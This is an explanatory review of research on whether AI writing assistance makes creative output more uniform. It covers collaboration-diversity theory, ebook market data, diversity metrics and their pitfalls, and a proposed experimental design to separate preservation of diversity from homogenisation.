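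The long record of games isolates the effect of AI better than most studies of writing do, because it shows where the trend was already heading. But it does not separate the effect of the program from the effect of how players learned its moves. Professionals who study with AI also have online games and large databases, which could spread a good opening quickly whether a person or a program invented it. Players also want to win, so some of the convergence may only mean that they have discarded weak openings, whereas novelists have no such reason to give up a plot.

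The Reddit stories in Sourati's study begin in 2018, less than five years before ChatGPT. If the internet had been making amateur fiction more uniform since the 1990s, they would show only the latest part of that trend.

### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

Liu reports that more and more writers deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that readers associate with AI. Liu presents this as an instinctive defence of human distinctiveness, but offers no data.

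Word counts in research papers provide some evidence that chatbots have changed published writing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracked 12 words that language models use unusually often and found that their use grew across six scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that some such words, including "delve", became rarer in preprint abstracts soon after people publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT in early 2024. Less conspicuous ones, such as "significant", kept becoming more common.

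The timing suggests that authors were reacting to the publicity, although newer models may also have used the notorious words less. Authors who reacted did not necessarily stop using AI, since someone can delete "delve" from a paragraph and keep the model's structure and argument. When everyone avoids the same few words, their texts become less recognisable as a model's work but no more different from one another. Studies that identify AI use by those words will also misclassify more assisted papers as human-written each year.

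## What diversity is worth to a collaboration and who has reason to protect it

If AI makes people's work more alike, that is a loss only if somebody could have used the variety. A company that prints the first slogan it receives gains nothing from a hundred different ones. So the last step in the argument from autonomy, that diversity makes collaboration valuable, depends on whether people build on the ideas, choose among them or use each one as it is.

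### Searching in different places

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a well-known argument about groups whose members build on one another's solutions. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that in their model, a perspective is how an agent represents the possible solutions to a problem, and a heuristic is how the agent searches among them. This meaning of perspective is narrower than the one used so far, which includes a person's experience and values. One agent works on the problem until it gets stuck, then another tries to improve the result. The group stops when no member can find anything better.

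Agents that represent a problem differently tend to get stuck in different places. A baker who thinks about ingredients may find that no small change to the flour or yeast improves the bread, while a chemist who thinks about temperature and acidity may see a small change to one of those that would.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes a simulation in which Hong and Page tested the idea. The possible solutions are points on a circle, each with a random value. An agent's heuristic determines which points it checks, such as those 1, 5 and 11 steps further round. Diverse teams of individually middling agents could outperform more uniform teams of top performers.

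According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, part of the reason is that experts resemble one another, because the best heuristics for a problem tend to be similar. A team of experts therefore explores fewer directions, and its members often get stuck at the same point. Random teams tend to be more diverse than expert teams when many heuristics are available and the problem is rugged, meaning that it has many solutions that are better than everything near them but not the best overall. If a problem has no such solutions, anyone who keeps making improvements will reach the best one.

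Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that one kind of agent is better on average than every other kind, and that for any solution short of the best, some agent can improve on it. In a large enough pool of candidates, the top performers are all copies of the best kind of agent, so the group gets stuck wherever one copy would. A large enough random group always reaches the best solution, because whenever one member gets stuck short of it, another can improve on the result.

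*Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) objects that the theorem contains only a simple insight, which people have misapplied. The paper proves straightforward versions of the theorem without using probability. The objection is strong because the result follows almost entirely from the assumptions, which compare a group that can't get stuck with a set of clones that can. An employer who hires the ten best applicants does not get ten copies of one person. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better, but people often disagree when they judge a poem.

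The simulation doesn't depend on clones, so it better supports the milder claim that a less able but more varied team sometimes wins. But its values are random, so what an agent learns at one point reveals nothing about the next, and real expertise has little room to help. Evidence from people is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes two experiments by Krause and colleagues with the same participants. The prediction held when they estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they solved an abstract statistical problem. Guesses about marbles that are too high can cancel out those that are too low, but combining different wrong methods is unlikely to produce the right one.

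People who all rely on one AI model are more like the theorem's clones than any team of human experts is. The model may find better solutions than most of them would alone, but they are likely to get stuck where it does.

### Choosing the best of many

Variety can be valuable even when nobody builds on anyone else's ideas, if someone picks out the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent ideas will be, on average, 2.51 standard deviations better than a typical idea.

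Now suppose that the ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so that the qualities of any two have a correlation of ρ. We can divide each idea's quality into a part that the whole pool shares and a part of its own:

quality = √ρ × shared part + √(1 - ρ) × own part

The shared part is the same for every idea in a pool and averages zero over many pools, so the benefit of choosing comes only from the ideas' own parts. The expected quality of the best of 100 ideas is therefore √(1 - ρ) × 2.51. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.77, about the same as for the best of 16 independent ideas. If AI caused that correlation, it would have to raise average quality by about 0.73 standard deviations to compensate.

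| Ideas to choose from | Expected best, independent | Expected best, correlation of 0.5 | Rise in average quality needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The two meta-analyses described earlier estimated that working with AI raises individual creativity by 0.27 and 0.54 standard deviations. With 100 ideas to choose from, these gains would offset the loss from correlations between ideas of about 0.20 and 0.38, respectively. With only one idea, similarity causes no loss, so any rise in average quality is a net gain.

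Embeddings show how similar ideas are in meaning, however, so we can't use them to infer how correlated the ideas' quality is. Two comedians can tell the same joke and get different reactions. A ski resort and a Christmas market are different business ideas, but a mild winter could ruin both. The experiments that found a loss of diversity measured similarity of meaning, so they don't show how much worse the best idea became.

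AI can also affect how good the best idea is by changing how much quality varies. Reducing the standard deviation by 29% would lower the expected best of 100 ideas as much as a correlation of 0.5 would. In Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment, 351 people rated the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100. When the model supplied complete metaphors, native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points at the 10th percentile and 4.5 points at the 90th. Non-native speakers' ratings rose only in the lowest fifth. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI raised the floor but not the ceiling. This is right for the non-native speakers, but the native speakers' better metaphors also improved.

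Finally, somebody has to recognise the best idea. If the selector's ratings correlate at r with true quality, the expected gain from choosing among 100 independent ideas shrinks from 2.51 standard deviations to r × 2.51. Dong and Yakura had three language models rank the metaphors, and the rankings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.38. A company that let one of these models choose among 100 such metaphors would therefore gain roughly 0.8 to 1 standard deviation in human ratings, instead of 2.5. People can have the same difficulty. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may be no better than small ones at complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate.

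A group can use variety either by choosing among independent solutions or by having members build on one another's. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) tested both methods in simulations and experiments. Which worked better depended on the problem's complexity and the individuals' skill.

### More books, but worse on average

With books, readers do the choosing. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied ebooks on Amazon, where the number of new titles rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran extracts from about 48,000 titles through an AI detector, which found almost no AI text in books from before 2023 but found some in more than half of those from 2025.

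The researchers measured quality mainly by how many ratings a book received, which tracks sales, and adjusted for how long it had been available. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Much of this gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large.

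Average quality fell as AI books multiplied, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that these books still raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Youngblood and colleagues point out that this reverses the pattern in the experiments, since the typical book got worse while the pool of books became more valuable.

An example from the paper helps explain how this can happen. If 200,000 books become a million and average quality falls by half a standard deviation, the 10,000th-best book improves from 1.64 to 1.83 standard deviations above the old average, because there are so many more books to fill the upper ranks. The 200th-best slips from 3.09 to 3.04. (The paper's figure shows it improving, but the stated numbers imply a decline.) The actual data have a similar pattern. In categories where releases grew faster,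 books further down the monthly ranking were better, but the top 200 were not.

The estimate of 7.2% is uncertain. In their January version, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. That figure was for the long run rather than a single year, but the change of emphasis is large. The abstract of a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, gives no figure and describes the rise as only modest.

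The study also can't measure how much readers lose when AI books are similar to one another. In its model of demand, every extra title gives each reader another chance to find something they like, so even a near-copy of an existing book adds value. The estimated gain for 2025 depends on a single number for how readily readers substitute one book for another. The gain falls to 3.2% if they substitute more readily than the main estimate assumes, and rises to 9.8% if they do so less readily. Reimers and Waldfogel took their main value for this number from earlier research and applied it to all books alike. If books written with AI are closer substitutes for one another than other books are, the true gain is smaller. The study is good evidence that a larger pool of books can be worth more even when the average book is worse, but it doesn't show that the pool became more diverse.

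### When variety adds little

Variety has little value when a task has one right answer that anyone can check. It also doesn't help when people need to do things the same way. For example, two hospitals that send patients to each other benefit from using identical forms.

Youngblood and colleagues describe research in which groups quickly settle on the same solution when everyone can see everyone else's. This works well for easy tasks, but groups with fewer connections keep enough variety to reach complex innovations that the fully connected groups never produce.

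Variety across a set of works also matters less when each recipient sees only one. Guests at a wedding hear only that couple's vows, which are no worse if they resemble vows at a wedding the guests didn't attend. The guests may still want the vows to express what the speaker feels, which is a reason to care about the speaker's perspective even where collective diversity has no practical use.

### Do people and AI gain from their differences?

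The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Fundal and colleagues cite in support of their argument, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. They lost ground in decision tasks. They did significantly better in creative tasks, but the average gain over the better partner was still not clearly above zero. The combination tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better. As models improve, the AI should more often be the better partner.

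Differences between people and AI are one possible reason for the better results in creative tasks. Another is that creative work is easier to divide. A person can keep one good paragraph from a model's draft and discard the rest, but someone making a decision has to judge whether to trust the model's whole answer.

Several later studies also found that combinations of people and AI do well. In the word-guessing game described earlier, groups that mixed people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. Youngblood and colleagues cite a caption-writing contest in which teams of people and AI took the top places, although the funniest captions came mostly from people. They also describe chains of contributors who wrote code together. Replacing the human who selected among versions with an AI did not make the results worse, as long as a human still wrote the instructions.

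None of these results shows that preserved diversity produced the gain. The people who wrote the coding instructions may have written better ones, in which case they would have helped even if they had all written the same thing. More diversity also doesn't guarantee better work. The mixed story networks produced more varied stories than the all-human ones, but readers did not rate those stories as more creative.

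Youngblood and colleagues describe the closest thing to a direct test, a game that involved no creative writing. Players in a network each had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' and could see only those neighbours. Some groups included bots that occasionally chose at random. Bots that had central positions and made few random choices helped their groups escape dead ends, while noisier or less central bots did not. A random choice contains no insight, so the variation itself must have helped. A similar test of creative collaboration would give teams sets of ideas with equal average ratings but different amounts of variety, then compare what the teams produce.

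### A private gain and a shared loss

A writer who uses AI gets the whole benefit of a better text but bears only a small part of any loss of diversity across everyone's writing, so writers may not protect that diversity even if it is valuable. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* calls creative diversity a public good and its decline a social dilemma, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave everyone worse off.

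Suppose that 100 writers draw on a common pool of ideas. Each writer who uses AI gains 5 points but makes the pool worth 0.1 points less to each of the 100. The first writer to use it is 4.9 points better off, while the others together lose 9.9 points. If all 100 use it, each gains 5 points and loses 10, for a net loss of 5. A writer who then gave up AI while the others kept using it would be even worse off, losing 5 points and regaining only 0.1.

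The ratings in Dong and Yakura's experiment show how large the private gain can be. The table gives the change from working without AI, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks changes that chance would rarely produce.

| What the model supplied | Native speakers: novelty and surprise | Native speakers: fit and explanation | Non-native speakers: novelty and surprise | Non-native speakers: fit and explanation |
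|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors and explanations | +4.8* | +3.1* | +0.8 | +3.7* |
| Explanations only | +2.9* | +3.2* | -0.2 | +1.5 |

Dong and Yakura conclude that the kind of help that benefits writers most also reduces variety most, since the metaphors became less varied when the model supplied them. Writers have a reason to prefer complete metaphors to no help, but it is less clear that they have a reason to prefer them to help with the explanation only. For native speakers, explanations alone brought the same gain in fit and more than half of the gain in novelty. In a direct comparison across both language groups, the two kinds of help differed by 1.3 points in novelty and surprise, which could have been due to chance (p = .178). The conflict between writers' interests and variety may therefore be milder than Dong and Yakura suggest, at least for native speakers. However, the ratings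 don't measure effort, and a writer in a hurry may prefer complete metaphors because they require less thought.

The researchers report one exception to the conflict. Non-native speakers who wrote their own metaphors and got AI help with the explanations in their native language received higher ratings than those without AI, and their metaphors were more varied. The paper's abstract describes this as a benefit of using one's native language, but writers who received complete metaphors in their native language did not show the same result. The group that did had at most about 40 people, who had chosen the language themselves. The idea is promising enough to test in an experiment that assigns the language at random.

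### What happens over generations

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models how this conflict could develop over time. In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few may do better than that person, and the next generation learns from the best of them. AI reduces both the average error and the spread of results. People who use it as a complement ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while those who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the output. In the main example, using AI as a complement reduces the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, and using it as a substitute halves both.

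The conflict follows from two formulas. If α is the average error and β measures the spread, the model's assumptions imply that

average learner's skill, relative to the person copied = -α + 0.58β

best skill among N learners, relative to the person copied = -α + β(ln N + 0.58)

The spread matters much more for the best learner than for the average one. Suppose α is 4, β is 1, and 100 learners all use AI in the same way.

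| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 100 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | -3.4 | +1.2 |
| Complement | -2.7 | +1.7 |
| Substitute | -1.7 | +0.6 |

In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the average learner does best using AI as a substitute. People in the model tend to adopt the habits of those who are more skilled, so this use spreads. But the highest skill in the group, which the next generation will copy, then rises by only 0.6 instead of 1.7. Groups that use AI as a substitute are ahead at first, but groups that use it as a complement overtake them after 18 generations.

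When the researchers let everyone mix freely, only the substitute users survived. Complement users could prevail when people belonged to groups with strong boundaries, because such a group keeps the benefits of its own variety and can outperform groups that have lost theirs. This suggests that a research laboratory or theatre company has more reason to protect diversity than an individual writer does, provided that its rivals can't copy what it discovers.

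The model assumes the loss of variety rather than demonstrating it, and the conflict between individual and group interests depends on the numbers. With the same percentage reductions, the average learner would do better with a complement if α were less than about 0.87β, and the same choice would then be best for individuals and the group. This could happen in tasks where learners make small errors on average but their results vary widely.

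### Competition and rewards for originality

In many markets people gain from being different, a benefit that the model by Zhong and colleagues leaves out. A novelist whose plot resembles everyone else's, for example, has to share the audience. Raghavan (2024) argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that competition will therefore reduce homogenisation, but by less than would be best for society.

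Suppose that 300 readers want a detective story and 100 want a ghost story, and that writers of the same kind of story divide its readers equally. If there are two writers, both will write detective stories, since 150 readers are better than 100. Together they reach 300 readers instead of 400. If one of them switched to ghost stories, that writer would lose 50 readers and the other would gain 150, so neither has a reason to be the one who switches. If there were four writers and all wrote detective stories, each would reach only 75 readers, so one of them would switch to ghost stories to reach 100.

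Raghavan proves both results for people who use the same AI tool. In his model, they can prompt the tool to give unusual answers more often, but they can't change the order of its answers from most to least likely. He also had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Which model did best depended on how strong the competition was. A model that is worse on its own can therefore be worth using because its answers are different.

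All the users in Raghavan's analysis want the same thing from the tool. Their works differ because they avoid duplicating one another, so the model shows how a market could produce varied works without drawing on varied perspectives. It leaves out markets in which people benefit from doing the same thing.

In their preregistered story experiment, Jo and Raghavan also tested whether rewards change how people use AI. They randomly assigned one of two goals to each of the 200 writers, some of whom had the chatbot and some of whom did not. Half were entering a competition with thousands of submissions, in which the most original quarter would receive a bonus of $2 to $7. The others were writing for an introductory class and would receive $2.50 for an A or $1 for a B, with no credit for creativity.

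Among people with the chatbot, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied stories, but their stories were still less varied than those written without it. On one embedding measure, stories written for this reward had an average similarity of 0.26 with the chatbot and 0.22 without it. The reward made no detectable difference among people without the chatbot. This doesn't show that the reward works only for people who use AI, because its effect on the others may have been too small to detect.

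The reward also changed how people worked. Most participants copied either a large part of their story from the chatbot or very little, and more of those rewarded for originality copied little. They spent up to 50% more time on the chatbot than the others, but the extra prompting didn't seem to make their stories more varied. Stories by people who copied little were about as varied as unaided ones, while stories by people who copied a lot were clearly more alike. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and because people chose how much to copy, those who copied little may have been more original writers to begin with.

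Heavy copiers had more experience with AI than light copiers (an average of 2.5 against 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4), so practice with chatbots may not be enough to protect diversity. The two goals also differed in ways other than the reward for originality. A competition with thousands of entrants may motivate people differently from a class assignment, and the competition's top bonus was nearly three times as large.

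The experiment shows that people can recover some diversity when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show that the diversity was worth the effort. Jo and Raghavan did not compare the stories' quality, so we don't know whether the more varied set contained better ones.

Somebody also has to offer the reward. Jo and Raghavan mention university admissions, where applicants already compete to stand out, and teachers, who could give marks for originality and personal voice. A publisher or a company running an ideas contest has a commercial reason to reward variety, since it can choose the best of a varied pool and keep much of the profit. But when the benefit is spread over all the readers of a language, each reader gains too little to make paying for variety worthwhile.

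## What a study must measure to tell preservation from homogenisation

In the story networks described earlier, people who worked only with other people wrote the least diverse stories. In the six-stage writing chains, people who worked without AI wrote by far the most diverse ones. The two experiments used different scales, so only the order within each row of the table is meaningful.

| Experiment | Diversity, people only | Diversity, AI only | What the researchers compared |
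|---|---|---|---|
| Story networks | 0.823 | 0.880 | Shared words |
| Writing chains | 0.53 | 0.19 | Embeddings |

Readers rated the AI stories as more creative in both the writing chains run by Li and colleagues and the networks run by Shiiku and colleagues, but the rankings for diversity were opposite. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as consistent with those of Shiiku and colleagues.

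### Why the rankings disagree

The measure is one possible reason. The invented sentences "A celestial dancer drifts among the galaxies" and "A cosmic ballerina floats past the stars" describe the same scene but share only very common words, so the word-based measure that Shiiku and colleagues used would treat them as almost entirely different. Embeddings would normally place them close together.

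AI writing seems to affect the two kinds of measure differently. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, the later version of the study of college admissions essays, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues report that people who use more varied words also tend to express more varied ideas. In text by language models, this link was weaker or reversed. Word variety may therefore be a fair estimate of the variety of ideas when people write alone, but a misleading one when some of the texts come from a model.

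The networks' common starting story could also explain the reversal. Because people kept its characters and objects, their stories would share words even if each contributor had added something different. In the writing chains, contributors started from a prompt rather than a finished story, and no chain borrowed from another. Shiiku and colleagues could estimate the effect of the starting story by deleting every word that occurs in it and recalculating the scores.

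The tasks differed as well. People elaborating on a story have good reason to keep most of it, whereas people planning a story from a prompt have to invent characters and events. GPT-4 Turbo's settings in the writing chains also made its plans more alike.

Scoring both sets of stories with both measures would show how much of the reversal comes from the difference in measures. Shiiku and colleagues calculated embeddings of their stories, but used them to draw a map rather than to score diversity. If the human stories in the networks were still the least diverse when scored with embeddings, the starting story or the task would be a more likely cause. New chains could then separate the effects of story and task by giving everyone the same story and asking some people to elaborate on it and others to write something new.

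### Paraphrase and style

Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so when the plots in a set are nearly the same, differences in wording can account for much of the remaining distance between stories. Paraphrasing may therefore explain why the average distance between stories in the all-AI writing chains rose by about 13% during revision. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that AI revision had produced new plots.

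*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), which presents a technique for reducing homogenisation, acknowledges that its distance measures can't distinguish different wordings of one idea from different ideas.

Measures based on surprise have a related weakness. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested one such measure on sets of texts that people had labelled as more or less diverse, and the measure did nearly as well as a standard embedding measure. In one collection, however, the less diverse sets were paraphrases of dramatic endings, which the language model scored as more surprising than the typical endings in the diverse sets. Ten versions of one strange ending could therefore score higher than ten different but ordinary endings.

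The opposite mistake is to measure only meaning and miss a loss of style. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly 800 human essays with a similar number written by language models on the same topics. When the embeddings represented meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays. With embeddings trained to represent style, it was 0.348 and 0.089. Measuring only meaning would have shown no loss of diversity, even though the models' essays were about three-quarters less diverse by the style measure.

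Even the result for meaning is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the pairs being averaged may be essays on different topics. The average would then hardly change if the models gave everyone the same argument on each topic.

Human readers can be misled too. Moon and colleagues found that readers considered the admissions essays written after ChatGPT's release more creative, although the ideas in them had become more alike. The more varied wording explained the higher ratings, even when readers considered many essays together. Having readers decide which essays share an idea is therefore safer than asking for an overall impression.

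### How far to trust a diversity score

Chen and colleagues checked the Vendi score and two other measures against the judgement of five PhD students. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of comparisons, a measure based on each proposal's similarity to the average of the set in 82%, and mean pairwise distance in 81%. Guessing would match it about half the time. Each student made 100 comparisons, which gives each figure a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, so the order of the three measures is uncertain.

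These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Language models wrote every proposal in a fixed format, which Chen and colleagues chose partly to keep style from affecting the scores. The students did not compare AI texts with human texts or judge stories. A measure that works when all the texts have a similar style may fail when a model has polished only one set.

Different kinds of measures also disagree. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found low agreement between measures of sentence form, such as shared word sequences, and measures of content. The content measures matched GPT-4o's judgements fairly well, but a language model is hardly an independent judge of whether texts by language models are alike. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that researchers widely use both kinds, as well as ratings by language models, but have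 rarely discussed how well they agree.

The case against mean pairwise distance, which Li and colleagues used, comes from a benchmark of 21 embedding measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides diversity into three components. For a set of stories, variety is the number of different plots, balance is how evenly the stories are spread over them, and disparity is how much the plots differ. The researchers built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changing one component at a time, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly.

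No measure was perfect. Mean pairwise distance did only about half as well on real sentences as on artificial data, and the researchers advise against using it. Graph entropy, which reflects how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread, did best overall. They recommend the Vendi score next.

A simple calculation shows why mean pairwise distance can miss a loss of variety. Suppose that a large set of stories has k equally common plots, that stories with different plots are a distance d apart, and that stories with the same plot are no distance apart. Two stories drawn at random share a plot with probability 1/k, so

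mean pairwise distance = d × (1 - 1/k)

When the number of plots falls from 50 to ten, a loss of four-fifths, the mean falls by only 8%, from 0.98d to 0.90d. That is about the same as the fall estimated earlier for the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study when writers could request one AI idea. An 8% fall could occur because most plots have disappeared or because every story has moved a little closer to the others, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the mean alone.

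The choice of embedding program also affects how well a measure works. Mean pairwise distance detected changes in variety and balance poorly with one program and reasonably well with another. With a third, it detected changes in balance well but changes in variety poorly. The benchmark used very large sets of single sentences, whereas most experiments on creative work compare a few dozen longer texts, so its ranking of measures may not carry over. Its results are still a good reason not to rely on one program and one score.

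Jo and Raghavan point out that there are millions of embedding models to choose from. A researcher who tried several could report whichever gave the most interesting result. They reduced this risk by specifying a set of measures in advance, some based on embeddings of meaning or style and others on shared words.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show preservation

A study with a good measure can still miss a loss of diversity if it has too few participants. Li and colleagues' comparison of writing chains shows how easily this could happen. In some chains a person wrote only the plan, and in others a person wrote only the draft. The first drafts differed in diversity by 0.03, with a 95% interval from -0.01 to 0.08, which was not significant (p = .35). After two rounds of AI revision, the gap was 0.08 and clearly significant. Li and colleagues infer that the diversity from a human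 plan survives AI revision better, which may be right. But the interval for the first drafts included 0.08, so the non-significant result did not show that the two kinds of chain started out equally diverse.

To show that diversity survived, researchers need an equivalence test. Before they collect data, they set a margin, the largest loss they would consider negligible. They then calculate a confidence interval for the change in diversity and conclude that diversity was preserved only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is usually 90%, which is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain. Researchers who would welcome a gain need only the test against a loss, known as a non-inferiority test.

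All the numbers in the next table are invented. Unaided stories have a mean distance of 0.50, and the researchers have decided that a change of up to 0.02 in either direction is negligible.

| People per group | Change in distance with AI | 90% interval | p value for any difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | -0.010 | -0.043 to +0.023 | .62 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | -0.002 | -0.009 to +0.005 | .62 | Diversity preserved |
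| 1,000 | -0.010 | -0.017 to -0.003 | .01 | A real but negligible loss |
| 1,000 | -0.040 | -0.047 to -0.033 | Below .001 | A loss too large to ignore |

The first two studies have the same p value, but only the larger one shows that diversity was preserved. The smaller study's results are compatible with a loss twice as large as the margin.

In the metaphor experiment, Dong and Yakura report that diversity stayed near its baseline when the model supplied only explanations. Averaged over native and non-native speakers, the similarity of the metaphors was 0.008 higher than without AI. If the groups were of similar size, the published p values imply a standard error of about 0.006 for this difference, which gives a 90% interval of roughly -0.001 to 0.017. When the model supplied complete metaphors, similarity rose by about 0.045. The experiment therefore rules out a loss of diversity that large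 from explanations alone, but not one about a third as large. Whether the result counts as preservation depends on where one sets the margin.

Diversity has no standard margin. The company that wanted the best of 100 ideas could base one on how much similarity a gain in average quality would offset. A margin is harder to choose for other purposes. Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested whether measures rank sets correctly, but did not establish whether people would notice a given difference in scores. When nine language researchers tried *emb-diversity*, a program that calculates such scores, one complained that its documentation gave little help in deciding whether a difference was meaningful. An experiment in which readers compare sets with known differences in diversity would give researchers a better basis for their margins.

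A study must also base its confidence intervals on the number of people, not the number of pairs of texts. Fifty stories form 1,225 pairs, but each story belongs to 49 of them, so one unusual story can affect 49 distances. In the writing chains, Li and colleagues scored each story by its average distance from about five others, then analysed the scores as if they were independent. Their intervals are probably too narrow as a result, though this could hardly explain a gap as large as that between the all-human and all-AI chains.

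### A study that could decide the question

Each feature in the table rules out a different explanation of the results, and none of the studies described so far has all of them. The museum study, for example, had no pairs of people.

| Feature | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Some people write alone | The task leads people to similar work even without AI |
| Some people write in pairs | Any partner would have the same effect as a model |
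| The researchers decide at random who writes with a model | People who choose to use AI already write more alike |
| Pairs of models also write | The texts by people and models are only as varied as models would make them without a person |
| Every condition has the same tasks and starting material | The instructions or a shared opening produce the difference |
| Everyone first writes something without help | The people in one condition were more alike from the start |
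| The study includes several models | The result depends on one model or its settings |
| Researchers score ideas, wording and stated viewpoints separately | Varied wording hides a loss of ideas, or a shared style makes different ideas look alike |
| Everyone writes again after losing access to the model | People's work became more alike only because they were borrowing from the model at the time |

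Each participant would write one piece alone and a second piece in the assigned condition. The researchers would vary which task came first. People may also change between the two pieces because they get tired or learn from practice, so the researchers would subtract the change among people who wrote alone both times:

effect of the model = (later diversity - earlier diversity, with the model) - (later diversity - earlier diversity, alone)

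Suppose diversity falls from 0.51 to 0.45 among people who get the model, and from 0.50 to 0.48 among those who don't. The effect of the model is then -0.06 - (-0.02) = -0.04.

The unaided work would also help show whose perspectives the later texts contain. Readers could look at an assisted text and try to pick its writer's earlier piece out of ten, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The same test with people who wrote alone both times would provide a baseline. If the assisted texts were just as varied but much harder to match to their writers, the variety would have come from something other than the writers' perspectives, such as randomly assigned AI personas.

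Readers might recognise an author by style alone, so they should also try the test with short, plain summaries of the ideas. People should write these summaries, because a model might make the summaries more alike. Other readers, who don't know which texts involved AI, could group the same summaries by idea. Researchers could measure wording with shared word sequences and an embedding of style. For essays, they could also score structure, such as the depth of the argument, which *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* measures.

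To measure viewpoints, a study needs tasks on which people disagree, such as an essay on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. A story about lost keys gives writers little occasion to express a viewpoint. Participants would state their opinion and their main reason before and after writing, and readers would record the opinion and reason they found in the essay. Suppose a shopkeeper opposes the ban because customers carry heavy goods, but submits a model's argument about personal freedom. If the shopkeeper still gives the original reason afterwards, AI has not changed the shopkeeper's mind, but readers of the essay won't learn about the heavy goods. If the shopkeeper now gives personal freedom as the main reason, the shopkeeper's perspective may have changed.

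The models should run at their ordinary settings, and people should write their own requests. In some groups everyone would use the same model, and in others participants would use several different ones. If only the groups with several models stayed as diverse as people writing alone, the variety of tools would explain that diversity better than people's autonomy would. To test autonomy directly, the researchers could also randomly assign participants either to settle the main idea themselves or to start from the model's.

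About a month later, everyone would write alone again on a new task, under supervision so that nobody could secretly use a chatbot. The researchers would compare the work of people who had used the model with the work of people who never had it. Some participants will not return, so the researchers should compare the earlier and later work of those who do.

With the invented figures used above, each condition would need about 250 texts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.02, assuming the model causes no loss. Since each text by a human pair needs two people, the basic experiment with one model would need about 1,000 participants. Testing several models or assigning people different degrees of control would require more. The larger study of story networks, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, recruited 1,363 people, so an experiment of this size is feasible.
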